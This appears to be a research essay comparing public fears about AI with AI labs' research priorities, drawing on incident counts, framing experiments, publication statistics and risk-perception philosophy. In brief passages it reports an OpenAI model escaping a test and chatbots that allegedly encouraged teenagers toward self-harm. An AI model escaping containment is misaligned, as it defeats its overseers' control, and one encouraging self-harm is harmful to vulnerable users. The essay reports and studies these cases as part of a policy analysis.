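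The same is true of electricity, because a household whose power bill rises by a few dollars a month has no incident to submit. MIT found only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. At least two cases from May to July mention data centres, but those two concern fabricated images or stories directed against the data centres.

A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no record either. If the chance of one were 5% a year, there would still be an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of four years without one, which is about the time since ChatGPT's release. The lack of a biological attack with AI is therefore weak evidence that the labs worry too much about one. Their safeguards may also have helped to prevent it. And if models are becoming more capable, past years are a poor guide to future risk.

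The records can confirm a harm more easily than they can rule one out. They support the public's fear of deepfakes and scams, and give both the public and the labs some reason to worry about control. They can't show that people are wrong about jobs or that labs are wrong about weapons, because both fears are largely about the future.

A large number of cases also does not prove that the labs have studied the wrong subjects. MIT linked about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video. Some of these systems come from companies other than the main labs, and more research on chatbot safety might not have prevented the harm.

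## Experiments on what changes people's fears

Reading about human extinction makes people take that danger more seriously, but in experiments it has not consistently made them less concerned about present harms. Critics of extinction warnings expected the warnings to reduce that concern. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

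### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

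Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts differed in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

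| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | first | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | first | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
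| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The effects are modest. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point and the rest staying the same. In the third experiment, participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

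The only estimate that favours the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold. The effect could be real, because a fake video may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the third experiment found no such fall, and it was larger and had each participant rate every harm instead of one of each kind.

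Hoes's summary is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Longer texts can have stronger effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI, and questioned them before and after reading. Afterwards, participants had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human work hardly changed, and the results on loss of control were inconclusive.

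The change in opinion about society is the most reliable of these results, because participants answered the same question both times. The questions on safety testing and loss of control were different before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change, or lack of it. The questions on work were about topics such as whether AI would match human doctors and teachers, so someone could give the same answer twice and still have become more or less afraid of unemployment.

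### Whether attention is a fixed quantity

The distraction argument assumes that people have a limited amount of concern. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, argues instead that people who worry about one harm from AI usually worry about others too. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment supports this, since reading about extinction also made people consider AI somewhat more capable of immediate harm. The polls in which ratings of different harms rose together support it too.

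However, rating scales are a weak test of whether concern is limited, because people can raise one rating without lowering another. Suppose someone rates deepfakes at 8 out of 10 and extinction at 4, and would give $70 of a $100 donation to a charity working on deepfakes and $30 to one working on extinction. After reading about extinction, they might raise its rating to 6, keep deepfakes at 8, and split the money $60 to $40. The ratings would show no distraction from deepfakes, even though the deepfake charity would get $10 less.

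Forced choices have the opposite problem, because every vote extinction gains must come from another harm, even if nobody has become less worried about that harm. A better test would randomly assign people to read about extinction or something unrelated, then have them divide real money or choose between candidates with different AI policies. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings and a petition in their earlier experiments, but they used the separate ratings to test for distraction.

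Public concern may also be less limited than front-page space or legislative debating time, since a person can worry about many harms at once. Even within those limits, coverage and debate of AI as a whole can grow by displacing other subjects, so extinction and deepfakes could both gain attention at the expense of, say, transport policy.

### Messages meant to make people act

Campaigners want to know which fears lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times on average.

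Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons scored modestly, and respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that would all get high ratings. But each question makes people pick a least compelling message as well as a most compelling one, so some messages must score badly even if all 18 are persuasive. The study also had no control group, and choosing a message as compelling is much easier than writing to a politician. The result therefore shows only that people found these three warnings about extinction less compelling than the alternatives,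 not that such warnings fail to move people.

Because each theme had three messages, one unpopular message can also pull down the theme's average. Mental health did badly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation. They acknowledge that they tested only a small selection of possible messages.

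Extinction also came last in a British experiment from March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

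The random assignment and the petition make this design stronger than asking people which message they prefer. But the petition total combines people who read about different harms, so it can't show which harm produced the most signatures. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the highest-scoring one. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

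The post is a less reliable source than a report by the researchers themselves. It also reports that the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, found concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues describe such concern as steady at around 60% in various polls.

Both experiments were meant to help campaigners. Social Change Lab had proposed tests of this kind in a Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, where it promised evidence that AI safety advocates could use immediately. This purpose doesn't make the results wrong, but it explains why the researchers measured willingness to act. Ranking by willingness to act can give a different order from ranking by fear.

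Job loss, for example, came first in the American test but well behind environmental harm in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, so the two rankings don't necessarily conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect the risk to their own job with political action, because they see retraining as their own responsibility. A new data centre, by contrast, gives people a specific project to oppose.

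Real incidents may make future dangers easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which participants recorded their reactions to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped a test. Participants then found future dangers much more plausible, and most had not heard of the incident.

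Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Participants were not randomly assigned to the old and new scripts, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the incident. The July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that support for safeguards depends less on a particular fear than the campaigners had assumed.

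Support for a policy can also depend on the alternative. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% of voters supported banning a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% supported a ban if the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. Voters' opinions may still be stable, since someone can consistently reject an unregulated project and accept a regulated one. Many of the 57% would therefore not oppose every data centre.

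### How long the changes last

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes of their reading a short text. The effect might fade by the following week, or grow as people encounter the same warning repeatedly. Participants in paid studies also read texts they might have skipped at home, and their answers have no consequences for them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after an hour-long Harvard talk in March 2026 based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how much views changed. People chose from seven ranges, so the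 median could only jump from one range to the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people chose the same range both times.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Among 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study.

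Experiments that follow people for longer are more useful for judging whether fears are stable. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes one in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to the workers' views on using AI in government decisions, although factual information about the technology could shift those views significantly. This is some evidence that people's opinions don't swing with each encounter with AI, but the study measured views on AI in government decisions rather than fear of harm.

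The experiments suggest that how strongly people fear something changes more easily than how that fear ranks against others. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated immediate harms above existential ones whatever they had read. An AI lab or a government could therefore trust a large, repeated difference between two fears more than a rise of a few points after a week of alarming news.

### Why autumn 2026 was not an experiment

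The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 couldn't have shown how much that month's warnings frightened people, even with an earlier figure to compare with, because it had no group of similar people who had missed the news. Several alarming events also happened close together, so anyone who attributed a before-and-after change to one of them would also be counting the effects of the others and any existing trend.

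A control group would help separate the effect of the warnings from other causes of rising concern. If concern rose by ten points among people who read the warnings and by seven among similar people who did not, the warnings would account for only three points. Comparing people who follow the news with people who don't is no substitute, because the two groups probably already had different views of AI.

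Even a randomised experiment that month would have underestimated the effect of the warnings, because many people in its control group would already have seen them on television. The earlier experiments make it plausible that the warnings raised concern, but they can't show by how much.

### Public attention and lab budgets

Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, not the managers who decide what AI labs research. A lab could move its bias researchers to work on weapons while people worried about bias as much as ever, or expand its work on bias because of lawsuits or customer complaints even as the public forgot about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals but not as an answer to questions about funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández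 and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The argument that extinction talk distracts institutions needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of it into steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and this distracts from present harms. Each step could be false, because ChatGPT's release may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment doesn't necessarily mean less work on present harms.

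A lab's budget is limited in any given year, but it can grow. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 20 of whom study bias. If it moves ten of those 20 to work on the risk of biological weapons, research on bias is halved. If it hires ten new people for that work instead, the share studying bias falls from 20% to about 18%, but the same 20 people still study it. Counts of papers are too rough a measure of effort to distinguish these cases. Telling them apart would require figures on staff and spending by topic from before and after the lab changed its priorities.

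## Explanations for the mismatch

Researchers, former employees and the labs have given several reasons why labs publish more on weapons and loss of control than on jobs or privacy, and most of these reasons can be true at once. Commercial incentives fit the evidence best, but they can't be the whole cause, because university researchers also write few papers on high-risk uses of AI.

### Beliefs about severity

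A lab may care more about the worst harms than about the most common ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The plan covers only harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity. It names four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrates on technical defences against the first two. Mass unemployment would probably fit best under structural risks, and higher power bills would be outside the plan's scope.

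Founders' beliefs are one likely source of this priority. Delaney and colleagues note that the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Strauss and colleagues go further, arguing that alignment research and model testing grew out of a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic events, which later spread to universities through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford.

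Such beliefs fit the safety frameworks, which cover little except catastrophic risks, better than they fit the papers. If labs chose research topics by severity, work on models that seek power or act against their developers should be common, but it was rare in Delaney and colleagues' count, where human feedback was the largest category. Some researchers may work on human feedback because they fear a catastrophe, but a company unconcerned about extinction would also have good reason to study it.

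Founders' beliefs also don't explain well why so few of the company papers in Strauss and colleagues' count were about high-risk uses. Most of those papers came from Google and Microsoft, and neither company began with the aim of reducing AI risk, although DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, did.

Beliefs may explain more about the differences between labs. Delaney and colleagues say in their discussion that Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers (their corrected total is 19). They suggest that this could reflect Anthropic's own values and history rather than incentives that all companies share.

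Outside funders are a weaker explanation, since labs pay their own researchers. The conference tracker searched about 2,300 safety papers for links to a chosen list of safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was credited in 120 of them, or about 5%. The next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appeared in 10.

About 600 of the papers were linked to at least one organisation or funder on the list, including the labs. The linked share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026, so most of the field's growth came from researchers outside this network. The tracker could miss credits deep in an appendix, and it can't show whether a fellowship years earlier influenced someone's choice of subject. Still, these figures aren't evidence that a few funders determined what the whole field studies.

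### Research that only labs can do

Labs train the largest models, so they might sensibly concentrate on studying them and leave other subjects to outsiders, but this wouldn't explain why interpretability was their second-largest category. Delaney and colleagues consider the three labs particularly well placed to study safe development, but point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, which makes the subject suitable for universities.

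Labs also have data about their users that nobody else can see. Strauss and colleagues list chat logs, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models, and internal test results. If labs specialised in research that only they can do, they would therefore publish a lot on fraud, emotional reliance and the use of AI at work.

The labs do publish some research that depends on data outsiders lack, including Anthropic's Economic Index, the study of 3 million ChatGPT conversations and the reports on closed accounts. But if access to data determined what labs publish, such studies should be much more common. Access better explains why labs publish little on household power bills, which universities can study without a lab's help.

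### Commercial and legal incentives

Research on a product's harms can reduce its sales or lead to new regulation. Strauss and colleagues argue that this discourages companies from studying their own products closely or publishing what they find. They point to lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI over teenagers who formed romantic attachments to its bots, which allegedly encouraged them to harm themselves. Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic roleplay. This product decision supports the idea that companies put engaging products first, but it doesn't show that anyone stopped a study.

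Delaney and colleagues analysed the incentives for each research technique by asking whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. The table summarises their answers for six of the techniques.

| Technique | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | fewer offensive answers | fewer illegal answers | much more helpful chatbots |
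| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | little effect on customers, but attracts skilled staff | helps with rules on explaining decisions, but could bring such rules sooner | indirect, through better understanding of models |
| Robustness | 10 | fewer embarrassing failures | helps meet strict standards in areas such as surgery and driving | allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | supports claims of safety, unless the model fails | helps meet testing requirements | some insight into improving models |
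| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | small benefit, as the danger is mostly in the future | hard to regulate directly | could make models less capable |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | could alarm the public | could lead to new rules and legal liability | little |

More useful techniques tend to have more papers, with the most useful technique ranked first and the least useful ones near the bottom. Delaney and colleagues judged the incentives themselves in the same report that counted the papers, so this pattern is not independent evidence that incentives explain the counts. They also expect companies to favour the parts of human-feedback research that bring quick benefits over more speculative methods, such as having two models debate each other.

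The reputation column doesn't support the idea that companies simply avoid studying everyday harms. A chatbot that insults people embarrasses its developer immediately, so the developer has a reason to study the problem. That incentive is weaker when nobody knows whom to blame. Delaney and colleagues make this point about accidents involving several companies' AI systems, and it also applies to unemployment, because a translator who loses clients can rarely trace the loss to one model.

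Legal liability gives companies another reason not to look for harm. A court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it can be shown to have known that its product may be unsafe. Delaney and colleagues raise this problem about research on deliberately deceptive models, so the fear of liability could discourage work on loss of control as well as on everyday harms.

Social media companies have already faced this problem in court. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube’s Design in Harm* reports that juries found Meta liable for harm to minors in New Mexico, and both Meta and YouTube liable in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, the plaintiffs relied heavily on evidence of the companies' internal conduct.

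Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked some of the company's internal research in 2021. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes growing concern since then that companies will do less research on sensitive subjects or restrict access to it. This is evidence that companies have an incentive to do so, but it doesn't show that research at AI labs has actually fallen. Silence also carries a legal risk, since the California jury found that the companies had failed to warn parents and children that their products were addictive.

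### Withheld findings

Some former employees say that labs hold back unwelcome results. In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on economic harms such as job losses. eWeek's account of that report, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), describes the September departure of Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher. In a farewell message, he wrote of a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left.

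OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was releasing the technology. Taking responsibility could mean either publishing a finding or holding it back until the company had a solution, and Kwon's reply is consistent with both.

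Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is known for political crisis management. This arrangement could let people responsible for OpenAI's reputation influence its economic research, but it doesn't prove that they did. In 2026, OpenAI published Richmond's estimate of how many American jobs were at higher risk of automation, so it doesn't withhold every unwelcome result.

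Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and helped write several versions of its publication rules, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* in October 2024 that the company's limits on publishing had "become too much", though he considered some limits reasonable for a company. He also left because he wanted to be more independent and felt he had finished much of the job.

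Google DeepMind's reported restrictions covered more than research on harms. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. The new rules reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

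Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told a newspaper DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Fear of bad publicity about Google's own products can't directly explain why DeepMind would withhold research on OpenAI's models.

Publication figures are consistent with growing secrecy but don't prove it. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Output also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. DeepMind's publication rules can't explain the declines at the three universities.

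Secrecy also affects research on the dangers that labs study most. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to leave some robustness research unpublished because it could help attackers get around safeguards. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both companies had promised evaluators independence but were worried about trade secrets.

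Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it usually removed confidential details and didn't want to approve whole reports. Withholding can explain the mismatch only if labs hold back findings on everyday harms more often than findings on weapons or control. The cases reported so far don't show whether they do.

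### Laws about catastrophic risk

Labs have a reason to study whatever regulators want them to test. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of some general-purpose models, and a 2023 order by President Joe Biden, since revoked, required developers to share safety test results with the US government. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may want to develop the tests themselves so they can influence them. A company might design a test that suits its models' technical details, or one that is easy to pass.

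Laws are a weak explanation for the older counts of lab papers, because both counts ended before the EU published its code of practice and before California's law on catastrophic risk took effect. Labs may have been preparing for such rules, but they also wrote the first safety frameworks that lawmakers later built on, so in those years their influence on the laws was probably at least as strong as the reverse.

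Laws may now have more influence on which harms labs cover. OpenAI started covering manipulation again in the framework it wrote to comply with new laws. This is one of the clearest cases of legal requirements changing a lab's coverage, although the framework is a policy document, not a research programme.

Some laws also encourage research on everyday harms. Unlearning, which makes a model lose specific knowledge, first attracted interest because EU data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Delaney and colleagues left unlearning research on privacy out of their count because it was less relevant to large-scale risks. Anyone using their figures to show that laws steer labs towards research on catastrophes would miss this privacy work.

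### Work that nobody writes up

A lab can also work on a harm without producing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although companies widely use filters to block harmful requests and answers. Companies also revise their models in response to user feedback, and their research teams now work closely with product teams. One reason Delaney and colleagues give for not publishing is that people may not want to go through the process of writing a paper.

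A count of papers can miss efforts like OpenAI's work on mental health. In October 2025, the company reported its new tests in an addendum to a system card. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their count, so they would have missed the addendum even if it had appeared in time.

The best evidence that companies measure harms without publishing the results comes from social media. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, compared internal documents from Meta and TikTok that emerged in American lawsuits with the risk reports the companies publish under EU law. It found that the companies' public safety claims consistently differed from their internal data. Internal figures showed that safety tools such as screen-time limits were often used by fewer than 2% of minors. In 2023, Meta found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors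 in three months.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a company is deliberately keeping research secret or just isn't interested in writing papers. In July 2026, Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a Tennessee jury that the company had restricted access to a large study of young Instagram users' harmful experiences and had not disclosed its findings (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). Meta is one of the main AI labs, but a case about Instagram doesn't show how it or other companies handle research on chatbots.

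### Companies compared with universities

University researchers don't sell chatbots, so comparing their papers with the companies' is a rough test of whether commercial incentives explain the mismatch. The table shows the share of each group's generative AI papers that matched Strauss and colleagues' keywords for high-risk subjects. The shares come from the study's authorship-adjusted counts and totals.

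| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Disclosure | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Behavioural effects | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Commercial use | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any of these | 4.4% | 6.1% |

If companies had covered high-risk uses at the universities' rate, about 93 of their 1,527 papers would have been on these subjects, instead of 67. High-risk uses might therefore have remained a minor subject even without commercial pressure.

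Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, which fits the usefulness explanation because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. The difference between the overall shares is larger without the papers that deal only with accuracy, at about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. Companies covered misinformation about a third as often as universities did.

But fear of liability doesn't explain the whole pattern. It should make companies avoid behavioural effects and copyright, the subjects of several lawsuits, yet they covered both about as often as universities did. Very few papers cover either subject, so a few more could change this result.

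Strauss and colleagues classed 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers as research on safety and reliability, so companies don't avoid safety in general. They differ from universities in which safety subjects they choose.

Universities are an imperfect comparison because company decisions also affect their research. Strauss and colleagues note that outside researchers lack data on how people use AI products, and that academic partnerships often give companies the right to approve publications. Universities might have studied emotional reliance much more with access to ChatGPT's records. Commercial incentives could therefore be reducing the number of papers from both companies and universities.

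Shared research habits may also keep both shares low. Silva and Oduro found that safety researchers rely mostly on automated measurements and rarely study people. A researcher can run a benchmark in a few days but needs much longer to find out whether a chatbot has made people lonelier. This difference in time would affect both universities and companies, whatever their views on extinction or their commercial interests.

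The comparison can't test explanations for the lack of papers on unemployment or electricity, because the keywords don't cover either subject.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Figures on staff and budgets by topic would show whether labs neglect everyday harms or just publish little about them. If a lab had 30 people working on emotional reliance but published only one paper a year on it, a belief that only catastrophes matter would be a poor explanation for the lack of papers.

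Records of publication reviews would then help show whether a lab was withholding research or its staff weren't writing it up. If those 30 people proposed ten papers and managers approved one, the lab was probably withholding research. If they proposed only one, they may have lacked the time or interest to write more, or they may have expected a rejection, so interviews with staff would still be useful. Comparing these records with those for weapons research would show whether managers rejected papers on everyday harms more often.

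Researchers could use a new legal requirement to test whether laws affect what labs publish. If a state required labs to study emotional reliance among teenagers, researchers could compare the change in the number of studies on that subject with the change for a harm the rule didn't cover. Without the second harm for comparison, they could mistake a general increase in publishing for an effect of the law.

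Lawsuits may produce some of this evidence first. The states suing OpenAI could obtain internal documents about what the company knew and which studies it chose not to publish, as plaintiffs did in the cases against Meta. But lawyers look for documents that help their case, so damaging emails would reveal little about how a lab divides its budget among harms.

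## Whether public concern should set research priorities

Public concern is a good reason for AI labs to study a harm, but a poor guide to how many researchers should work on it, because that also depends on how far research could reduce the harm and who else is studying it. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have long argued over how much public fears should guide science and regulation, mostly in debates about pollution, nuclear power and medicine.

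### What an informed public would choose

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed an ideal called well-ordered science, in which researchers work on the questions that citizens would choose after learning about the options and listening to one another. He thinks the public should have a say in research in this way rather than through opinion polls.

*Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a procedure for setting research priorities. Citizens start with different preferences, then revise them as they learn more and out of respect for what others want. They agree on which problems matter and how much. Impartial experts then estimate the chance that research would deliver what the citizens want, an arbitrator draws up several possible agendas, and the citizens vote. The meeting doesn't have to take place, because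 science counts as well ordered if real decisions match the ones the meeting would have produced.

A review in American Scientist describes the alternatives that Kitcher rejects. "Vulgar democracy" gives priority to whatever most people favour, which risks a "tyranny of the ignorant". Under "external elitism", scientists and their funders decide together. AI labs set priorities in a way that is close to external elitism, with company managers as the funders. Copying a safety agenda from poll results would be vulgar democracy.

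In *Well-Ordered Science*, Larroulet Philippi objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's ideal citizens would choose, so their choice can't serve as a benchmark. Kitcher had answered similar criticism by separating the ideal from the means of reaching it, but Larroulet Philippi thinks the problem remains. In *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, Keren (2013) argues that neither the traditional arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own reasons support adopting the ideal.

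Larroulet Philippi's objection matters less when a mismatch is large. A lab can't work out whether ideal citizens would put 12% or 15% of its safety researchers on emotional reliance, but it can reasonably guess that they wouldn't choose zero.

### Values and mistakes in public fears

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that ordinary people's judgments of risk reflect values that expert estimates leave out. Experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths a hazard causes each year. Laypeople could roughly estimate those deaths when asked, but their ratings depended more on whether a hazard was involuntary, unfamiliar, dreaded or able to kill many people at once. In one survey, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th.

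If Slovic is right, someone who fears AI surveillance more than chatbot errors may know that errors are more common but mind surveillance more because they never agreed to it. But people also give extra weight to disasters, so his argument supports the labs' work on biological weapons and loss of control as well as work on everyday harms.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes much of the public's fear to mistakes. *Laws of Fear* (2005) describes "probability neglect", the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. A government that follows such fears will spend too much on vivid dangers and too little on ordinary ones. Sunstein therefore wants governments to respond to people's values but not to their factual errors.

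In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) answered that the two are hard to separate, because people's cultural outlook shapes which risks they notice. In their view, expert cost-benefit analysis hides that risk regulation also endorses one contested outlook over another. They conceded that hiding this might be the best defence of Sunstein's approach, since it could keep a divisive fight out of the law. After Sunstein replied, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that anyone committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss popular perceptions as faulty reasoning.

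Both sides may be right, but about different fears. One test is whether people would still have the fear if they accepted the experts' forecast. Someone who expects AI to eliminate half of all jobs might worry much less if they believed the figure was 5%. But a person who dislikes the idea of children confiding in chatbots might feel the same even if every study found the children unharmed.

Sunstein's criticism that people react to how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is can also be made of AI labs. Their safety frameworks concentrate on the worst outcomes, and nobody has measured how likely those are. A lab that dismisses public fears as unscientific has to show that its own priorities depend on more than how bad an outcome would be.

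### Who should decide

In his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, used spending figures to argue against priorities driven by fear (summarised in Zubler, 1994). A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste disposal cost $4.2 billion. At a toxic dump in New Hampshire where no children were eating the soil, an extra $9.3 million made it safe for them to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70.

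Breyer described a vicious circle in which public alarm pushes Congress to pass strict laws, scientific uncertainty makes the resulting rules look arbitrary, and distrust of those rules causes more alarm. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, set priorities across government agencies.

At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joe Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had anticipated this criticism in his book. He argued that a single group would be easier for Congress and the public to control, because it would replace many separate decisions with a few clear choices and publish its criteria. By contrast, *Reforming Risk Regulation*, a paper on the Brookings Institution's website, finds most such reforms strongly inconsistent with democratic responsiveness. Zubler accepts much of Breyer's economics but thinks he underestimates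 ordinary people, since workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately.

Breyer's defence of experts doesn't apply well to AI labs. The civil servants he proposed would have had no product to sell, and Congress could have overruled them. Lab managers answer to investors, and they don't publish how many researchers they assign to each harm.

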